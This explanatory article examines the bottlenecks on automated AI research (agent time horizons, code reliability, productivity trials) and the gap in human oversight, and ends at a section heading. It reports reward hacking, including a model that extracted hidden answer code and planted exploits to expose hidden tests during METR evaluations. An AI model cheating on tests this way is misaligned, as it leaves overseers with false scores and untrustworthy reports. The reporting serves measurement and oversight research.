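# What limits the speed of automated AI research, and whether human oversight can keep up

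## The AI research loop and what a bottleneck is

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems. For most of the field's history, people did all of it. In the last few years, AI companies have handed a growing share to AI agents, which are language models that can run code, use software tools and work on a task for hours without step-by-step instructions. This work produces new models, which are then used to help develop the next generation. This cycle is the AI research loop, and AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do parts of it.

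In a 1964 passage quoted in *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion". Nine economists argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) that this need not happen, because new ideas may get harder to find or one part of the loop may hold back all the others.

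### One turn of the loop

The research institute Epoch AI, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), divided the work of a leading AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Suppose a team suspects that adding worked solutions to the training data would make its next model better at mathematics.

People still decide which ideas get staff time and chips first. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of its coding agents' output. Agents are better at the smaller choices inside a project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test on 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Various versions of Claude, Anthropic's model,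 saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best of April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments, where the human's move had been a strong one, it preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time. The 64% therefore applies only to moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and it measures choices about what to try next, which are much easier than deciding what is worth working on.

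The team then has to turn the idea into an experiment. This might require two small models, one trained with the worked solutions and one without, plus the dataset and the code to train and compare them. Agents now write most of the code. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged (added to its shared codebase) as of May 2026, and that Claude matches or beats skilled people at executing an experiment that someone else has specified well. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about what they expected. The two most optimistic thought that agents would be implementing experiments from a plain-language description within five years. If the companies' accounts are right, agents reached that point in about two years.

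Next the job runs on a cluster of chips, where agents monitor it, read the logs and repair faults. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Anthropic reports that after a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days. Large runs are harder for agents to handle because the people who manage them rely on rules of thumb and improvised fixes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) found only limited data on how well AI helps with these runs.

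If the model trained on the worked solutions scores higher, the team still has to work out why. The extra data may have helped, the difference may be luck, or some test questions may have slipped into the training set. Agents draw the charts and look for patterns across runs, but Owen's interviewees put interpreting results among the hardest tasks to automate, and Anthropic still lists judging which results to trust as a human advantage.

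If people find the result convincing, an engineer merges the change. At Anthropic, engineers direct and review the code that Claude writes, and an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. The company then combines this change with others that worked and trains a full-size successor model. Agents help with the code and monitoring, but people decide whether to commit chips to the training run.

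The last stage is evaluation, in which staff test what the new model can do and whether it behaves safely. Agents run many of these tests and grade some of them. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both use models to judge whether their coding agents succeeded at a task. People decide whether to release the model. Once the company is using the new model internally, that model becomes the agent that works on the next turn of the loop.

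Evaluation is vulnerable to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test or objective by a route that its designers did not intend, and this can undermine the work of every earlier step. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. An agent could score well by finding a better method, but hypothetically it could also tamper with the timer or store the answers that the checks look for. The score would be the same or better, so a team that relied on it alone would carry a worthless improvement into the next model.

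Epoch AI rates how much of each task AI does, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Anthropic applied this scale to its own R&D. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above in August, and none had reached level 5. Anthropic based the figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale quite subjective, so the rise since February is probably more informative than the exact percentage.

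### Bottlenecks, costs and delays

A bottleneck is the step or input that limits the speed of the whole process, so speeding up anything else gains little. A simple way to test whether something is the bottleneck is to give the team slightly more of it, change nothing else, and see whether improvements arrive faster. If they do not, the bottleneck is somewhere else.

Many expensive things are not bottlenecks by that test. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 worth of agents a day at the company's public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. This spending doesn't slow anyone down as long as the company can pay and enough chips are available. The supply of agents becomes a bottleneck when researchers have useful work for more agents but can't get them.

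A delay is the time between making an improvement and benefiting from it. If a successor model takes, say, six months to train, test and deploy, an idea from January can't help research until July. The team can keep producing ideas in the meantime, so the delay postpones results without reducing their number. But it can limit the speed of research when the loop depends on its own earlier improvements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the loop mathematically and finds that, once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle caps the rate at which gains can compound. Running more experiments does not raise that cap, because each round of gains has to wait for the successor model that incorporates them.

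For steps that follow one another, a formula from computing gives the size of the effect. Amdahl's law covers a job of which only one part gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the accelerated part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If the original time is 1, the untouched part still takes 1 − p and the accelerated part now takes p/s. The new time is (1 − p) + p/s, and the speed-up is 1 divided by that sum.

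Suppose coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and becomes ten times faster. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its original time, so it goes about 1.56 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only 1.67 times faster. The rest of the work is now the bottleneck, so larger gains have to come from speeding it up. If the team halves the time that work takes, and coding stays ten times faster, the total drops to 0.34 and the project goes 2.9 times faster than at the start.

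Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. It says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, though, and people choose different work when code takes less effort to produce. Anthropic's staff now build exploratory tools and fix old faults that they would otherwise have left alone. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, although the company's supply of chips had also grown. The formula is therefore a first estimate for a team that changes its plans like this.

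### Inputs that can and cannot replace each other

Amdahl's law is about time, while economists studying the loop focus mostly on inputs, such as staff, agents, chips and data, and how they combine.

Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. Experiment scripts and chips are complements, since a team with only enough chips for five runs gains little from a hundred new scripts. Two inputs are substitutes when one can do the other's job, as when a coding agent writes a routine script that a programmer would otherwise have written. The same agent can be a substitute for the person who used to write the script and a complement to the person who can check it.

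An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. If research output had a constant elasticity of 0.5 with respect to the number of agents (again an invented figure), one per cent more agents would produce about half a per cent more research, and twice as many agents would produce about 1.4 times as much. An elasticity near zero means that the team already has plenty of that input. Cunningham and colleagues stress that elasticities may fall as the loop speeds up, because the inputs that have not kept pace become scarce.

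The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output however much of the other there is, while if it is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. Much of the disagreement about automated AI research is over whether the elasticity between agents and chips is above or below 1, that is, whether cleverer agents can get by with fewer experiments.

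"Chips" here covers three uses of computing power, or compute. Training compute goes into the final runs that produce finished models. Experiment compute goes into trial runs, such as the two small models in the mathematics example. Inference compute goes into running existing models, including the agents that do the research. Cunningham and colleagues separate the three because training compute raises the finished model's ability directly, while the other two help researchers find better algorithms, which reach the same ability with less training compute. A company can therefore have enough inference compute to run all the agents it wants but too little experiment compute for their trial runs.

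### Speed and acceleration

Speed is how fast AI systems are improving, and acceleration is whether that improvement keeps getting faster. Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its algorithms every year for ten years. That is very fast, about a thousandfold improvement, but Cunningham and colleagues would not count it as acceleration because the growth rate stays the same. If the doubling took twelve months, then nine, then six, progress would be accelerating. They would call that acceleration self-sustaining only if it happened without growth in outside inputs, such as the company hiring more people and buying more chips every year. Whether the AI research loop can sustain its own acceleration depends on how strongly better models feed back into research.

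Burtsev also distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress, in which each gain leads to a larger one. In the simplest version of his model, more compute, money or staff speeds up progress without changing whether it is self-amplifying. The loop can also become self-amplifying some time before anyone could see it on a chart. These are properties of a model, not measurements, but they are a good reason not to infer acceleration from a steep benchmark curve.

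The term "recursive self-improvement" blurs the distinction. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, notes that some writers use it for any process in which models help build better models, while others use it only for growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential.

### Oversight

The people responsible for the loop have to oversee it as well as speed it up. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI R&D as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it so that it produces what people want. An engineer who approves code she cannot follow lacks the first, and an auditor who follows everything but cannot stop anything lacks the second. Automation can help oversight by freeing researchers' time for checking and leaving detailed logs to check, but it also produces more code, experiments and decisions to review, and researchers may lose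 the close knowledge of the systems that they gained by building them by hand. The oversight gap, in Chan and colleagues' terms, is the difference between the oversight the process needs and the oversight it gets. Four inputs affect both the speed of the loop and the size of that gap: how long agents can work alone, how reliable their code is, whether their experiments are valid, and how much compute they have. The question is how far each of them limits the loop today, and whether easing those limits makes the need for oversight grow faster than people can meet it.

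## Autonomy length, or how long an agent can work without help

Autonomy length is the length of the longest task an AI agent can complete without human help, measured by the time a skilled human would need for it. The most widely used estimate is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than the agent's running time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour.

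### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics chip.

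METR first times people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. Agents then try each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

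P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number to a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found that this is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a five-hour 50% horizon would be 80% reliable only on tasks of about an hour.

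The human times are a weak point. When METR tried the method on repairs to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a small and biased sample of people. These problems are a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of anyone's job, but they are a weaker objection to comparisons between models tested on the same tasks. If every human time were double the correct value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the growth rate would stay the same. However, errors that affect only the long tasks, where METR has the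 least data, would distort the growth rate.

### The readings so far

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The first five rows of the table come from that work. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its current values for the newest models in the January set are somewhat lower.

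| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

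The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days for 2019 to early 2025. On the newer, larger suite, METR got 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of that difference comes from the choice of tasks, since the old suite gives 109 days for models since 2024. The new suite lowered the estimated horizon of the first GPT-4 by 35% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which makes growth between the two models look faster. The horizon has clearly grown faster since 2024 than before, but the exact doubling time is much less certain.

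The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR is running out of difficult tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those, relying on estimates for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives both of these as reasons not to take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

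A month later METR (2026) ran into a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

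The horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts. If METR counts them as failures, which is its usual rule, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. If it discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (the upper end is more than five years of full-time work).

None of the three rules measures ability cleanly, and METR does not regard any of them as robust. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate what the model can do. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts would be fair if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR judged from other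 benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals on software and research tasks. For a research team, the lowest figure is probably the most useful, because a task that an agent only appears to have done still needs doing, and the attempt may leave a false result behind.

METR has since moved to longer and messier tasks. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks, including a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on a wider set of evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable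 Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the updated chart includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

### From half the time to nearly always

A 50% horizon is of limited use to a team that needs correct work nearly every time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could cause more failures than the 1% being measured. Estimates of the horizon at high reliability therefore depend on the shape of the curve fitted to the rest of the data.

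The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest shape in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance:

success = 0.5^(t/H)

H is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life, and t is again the time the task takes a human. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps and the agent could rarely recover from failing any one of them.

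The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. For 80%, t/H = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about 32% of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

METR's measurements on its older suite provide a test of the first of these predictions. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the GPT-5 figures below from METR's report on that model. The fourth column uses a second formula, explained below the table.

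| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon if it falls (k = 0.6) | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 9 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 21 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 44 min | 27 min |

The constant rate works well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data when Ord wrote the essay. For Opus 4.5, it predicts 93 minutes, far more than the measured 27.

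Gus Hamilton then tried the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

success = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

If k is 1, this is the constant-rate model. If k is below 1, the failure rate starts high and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that this had probably refuted his hypothesis. Most agents had a k of about 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37. Newer models had lower failure rates overall, but k had hardly changed over the years.

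With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon. That is much closer to the measurements for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, but further from those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.5's ratio of 27 to 289 implies a k just under 0.5, yet Hamilton's fit to all the data gave Opus 4.5 about the same k as other agents. Ord says he is puzzled and suspects noise, since there isn't much data on any single model.

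A falling failure rate could mean that agents make fewer mistakes as they get further into a task, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. The curve can't distinguish between these explanations because it relates success to the length of the whole task and doesn't record when an agent went wrong. If agents nearly always succeed at some tasks of a given length and nearly always fail at others, average success falls more slowly with length than it would if all were equally hard. METR's data on GPT-5 give the second explanation some support. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

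The difference affects how a team should divide up its work. *On economics of ASI agents*, another forum post, assumes that an agent's failure rate really does fall as it works. It argues that splitting a long plan among several fresh agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each fresh agent starts again at the high early failure rate. If the curve comes from a mixture of tasks instead, the argument fails, because a fresh agent would be no more likely to fail than one that had been working for hours.

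It also affects how much retrying helps. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. But retrying doesn't help on tasks that GPT-5 always failed, so on tasks of that length no number of attempts would raise its success rate much above two thirds. Retrying also only works if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded.

Estimates of the 99% horizon differ widely. For a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the constant-rate formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the Weibull formula with k at 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. METR's own logistic curve gives a little under a minute and a half if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Ord reports a larger gap between the Weibull and logistic estimates, with the Weibull figure one twentieth of the logistic one. The logistic curve fits the data slightly better.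 Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he thinks the main conclusion may be that nobody knows the 99% horizon.

If horizons at every success rate double every four months, a constant failure rate implies that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about two years after the 50% horizon. Under a Weibull curve with k fixed at 0.6, the delay would be more than three years. How much this delay slows research depends on the work. A wrong answer does little harm when a test catches it immediately, as when an agent tries to make a program run faster. If a mistake could go unnoticed in an experiment for a month, the 50% horizon is almost irrelevant.

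### Why longer stretches speed up research

If an agent can be trusted with 30 minutes of work at a time, a project that would take a skilled person 40 hours breaks into 80 stretches, and someone has to check each one before the next begins. If the agent can be trusted with three hours at a time, there are about 13 stretches.

Working longer without help can speed up a project considerably, because the agent spends less time waiting for people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent needs 10 hours of its own working time for a project that would take a person 40, and that each check takes half an hour, including the time before anyone notices that the agent has stopped. If the agent needs a check after every stretch of work that would take a person half an hour, the project needs 80 checks and takes 50 hours, longer than the person would have needed alone. If those stretches are about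 three hours long, it needs 13 checks and takes about 16.5 hours. In practice the saving would be smaller, since some stretches would fail and need repeating, and longer stretches usually take longer to check.

Further increases in autonomy length soon bring smaller gains. Lengthening the stretches from 30 minutes to three hours removes 67 checks, but lengthening them to the full 40 hours removes only 12 more. By then, most of the time goes to the agent's 10 hours of work or the experiments it is waiting for. Greater autonomy length still helps by letting people hand over larger projects, but it is no longer the bottleneck in this one.

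Autonomy length also determines how many agents one person can run. At four times human speed, an agent finishes work that would take a human 30 minutes in seven and a half minutes, so a researcher running four agents would have new work to check about every two minutes. If each stretch were three hours of human work, the researcher would have new work to check about every 11 minutes. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

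### Benchmarks and real research work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can score. In a workplace, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal can change halfway through, and, as Lee points out, people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. Agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks, so messiness seems to lower the horizon without slowing its growth, although software could score even the messy tasks in this comparison.

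OpenAI has studied the tasks that its own researchers give to agents. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

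A few days is longer than any reliable METR measurement, but METR's agents work alone, while the definition of the intern includes human direction. In OpenAI's data from the six months before the announcement, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and agents needed more steering as tasks grew more complex. The announcement therefore doesn't establish an autonomy length of several days, or even of eight hours at a 50% success rate.

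The intervention figure counts a one-line clarification the same as help that saved a failing task, and researchers may step in to save time when the agent would have succeeded anyway. The agents also changed a great deal over the period it covers, so the rate at the end may have been lower than the average. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, estimated how long a person would have taken, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The excluded cases may well include much of the open-ended research.

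OpenAI says that success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, across several ranges of task length. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's chart of real research tasks as flat. If Naam is right, the growth in the time horizons METR measures has carried over only weakly to the work that matters for automating AI research. It's hard to tell from the chart alone, because researchers choose what to delegate. They now give OpenAI's agents longer and more high-level work than in January, and harder requests can hold down the success rate even as the agents improve. Researchers' choices can also raise the success rate, since they learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them.

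Later evidence suggests that models at least perform worse on tasks that are harder to check. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do less well on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Models show a similar weakness on METR's own new tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, which is part of its staff's real work, the staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. But there is no doubling time yet for the parts of research that are hardest to check, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult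 to establish.

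## Code reliability, or how much of what agents write can be used

An agent working alone for three hours can produce thousands of lines of code. Code reliability is the share of agent-written code that does what people wanted without later repair. Most published figures measure something else, so it helps to distinguish four quantities.

Code written is everything an agent produces, including failed attempts. Code merged is what a team accepts into its shared codebase. Code that works does its job once people rely on it. Code that advances research helps produce a better model or a finding that somebody uses. An agent could write a flawless tool for browsing training logs, and a team could merge it, but it wouldn't advance research if nobody opened it. A team may also never merge the script for a one-off experiment, even though the result can change the next model, so counts of merged code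 miss a lot of research code.

On public software projects, people and agents propose changes as pull requests, which maintainers accept or reject. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 pull requests from agents with 6,135 from people. Maintainers merged 76.8% of the agents' requests and 82.8% of the people's. The difference is only a rough guide to reliability, because maintainers also reject working code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study in which most rejections happened because reviewers abandoned the request, it was a duplicate, or its build or tests failed.

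### When agent-written code saves time

Whether a team gains from agent-written code depends on three amounts of time:

net gain = time saved in writing − extra time spent checking − (extra chance of a defect × time to repair it)

"Extra" means compared with code that a person would have written, since human code also needs checking and sometimes breaks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent saves three hours of writing on each change, that checking takes an extra hour, and that a defect the check misses takes ten hours to find and repair. If one in ten of the agent's changes contains such a defect, repairs take an average of one hour per change, and the team saves an hour per change overall. If three in ten do, repairs average three hours, and the team loses an hour per change. The team breaks even at two in ten.

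A team that timed only the writing and checking would record a gain of two hours per change in both cases. Repairs come later and may fall to somebody else, so a team can lose time while recording a gain. With these numbers, another half hour of checking per change saves time overall only if it catches more than one extra defect in every twenty changes.

### What the AI companies report

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% covers only lines merged to production that the company could attribute to Claude. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from automatic tools. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for his company in April.

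These shares show who wrote the code, not how much the company gained. The eightfold rise in merged code per engineer is closer to a measure of output, but line counts can also rise because agents write longer code for the same job, or because people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says that work like this wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the fixes were useful but didn't save the company four years of work.

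Anthropic also has some evidence on whether the code works. It uses Claude to judge coding sessions, counting a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. *RSI Is the New AGI* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the rate for trivial and routine tasks is about 90%. The success rate is much closer to a measure of code reliability than a line count is, but it doesn't account for bugs found later, and the Claude judge may miss some of the same mistakes as the Claude that wrote the code.

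Working code also has to be clear enough for the next engineer to build on. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now roughly as good, though they don't all agree.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview to how much they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research on how badly people estimate their own productivity gains from AI.

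### Trials and surveys of productivity

METR's best-known result comes from a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach's blog post on the trial.

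That result applies to tools that are now well over a year old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, the cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

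METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. It believes developers benefited more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

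The developers' reluctance is some evidence that AI helps, but the first trial showed that people can misjudge whether it does, even right after doing the work.

Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they depend on the same unreliable self-assessments. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that the same tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. Their median estimate of how much more valuable AI had made their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI for things that are quick to make but not very important. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but doesn't matter much to the project.

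Even the lower range may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who know the earlier results best, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. This is a reason to discount the newer answers too, although the two results don't directly contradict each other, because the people and the questions were different.

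Anthropic's poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should reduce the effect of low-value extra work. METR suspects people answering Anthropic's surveys may instead think of the tasks they now do with AI. If so, the fourfold figure is more comparable to METR's threefold figure for speed than to its figures for value.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked what more than 100,000 developers did on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, rather than surveying them. The developers had begun using three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and return a finished pull request.

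They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. A comparison group from the same year could have included many developers whose AI use left no trace. The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each developer's earlier output. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software for others to use.

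| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

Adding across the rows gives the study's main results, a rise of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases. The commit total includes autonomous agents, but the release total doesn't, because they can't publish releases. Without these agents, commits rise by roughly 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

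People tend to become more active around the time they adopt any new tool, which could inflate the results. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub plan had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, had an effect of about 23%, far less than the 109% for interactive agents.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing a pull request or preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so more code can do little to make up for a shortage of human effort. They fitted the elasticity to the autocomplete results alone and describe the model as highly stylised. When they applied it to interactive agents, it predicted much smaller gains in files,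 commits and pull requests than they had measured. They take this as a sign that the newer tools also help with later stages, in which case the drop may shrink as agents improve.

The drop from lines of code to releases doesn't measure how much of the code is defective, because agents write wordier code and one release may now contain more new features than it used to. The study also covers only public projects and people who adopted the tools by the end of 2025. Still, app store data suggest that the extra software isn't worth much yet. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, while total use of new apps in their first three months stayed flat. The pattern might differ for an AI company's internal research code, which doesn't need to find customers.

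### How well merged code holds up

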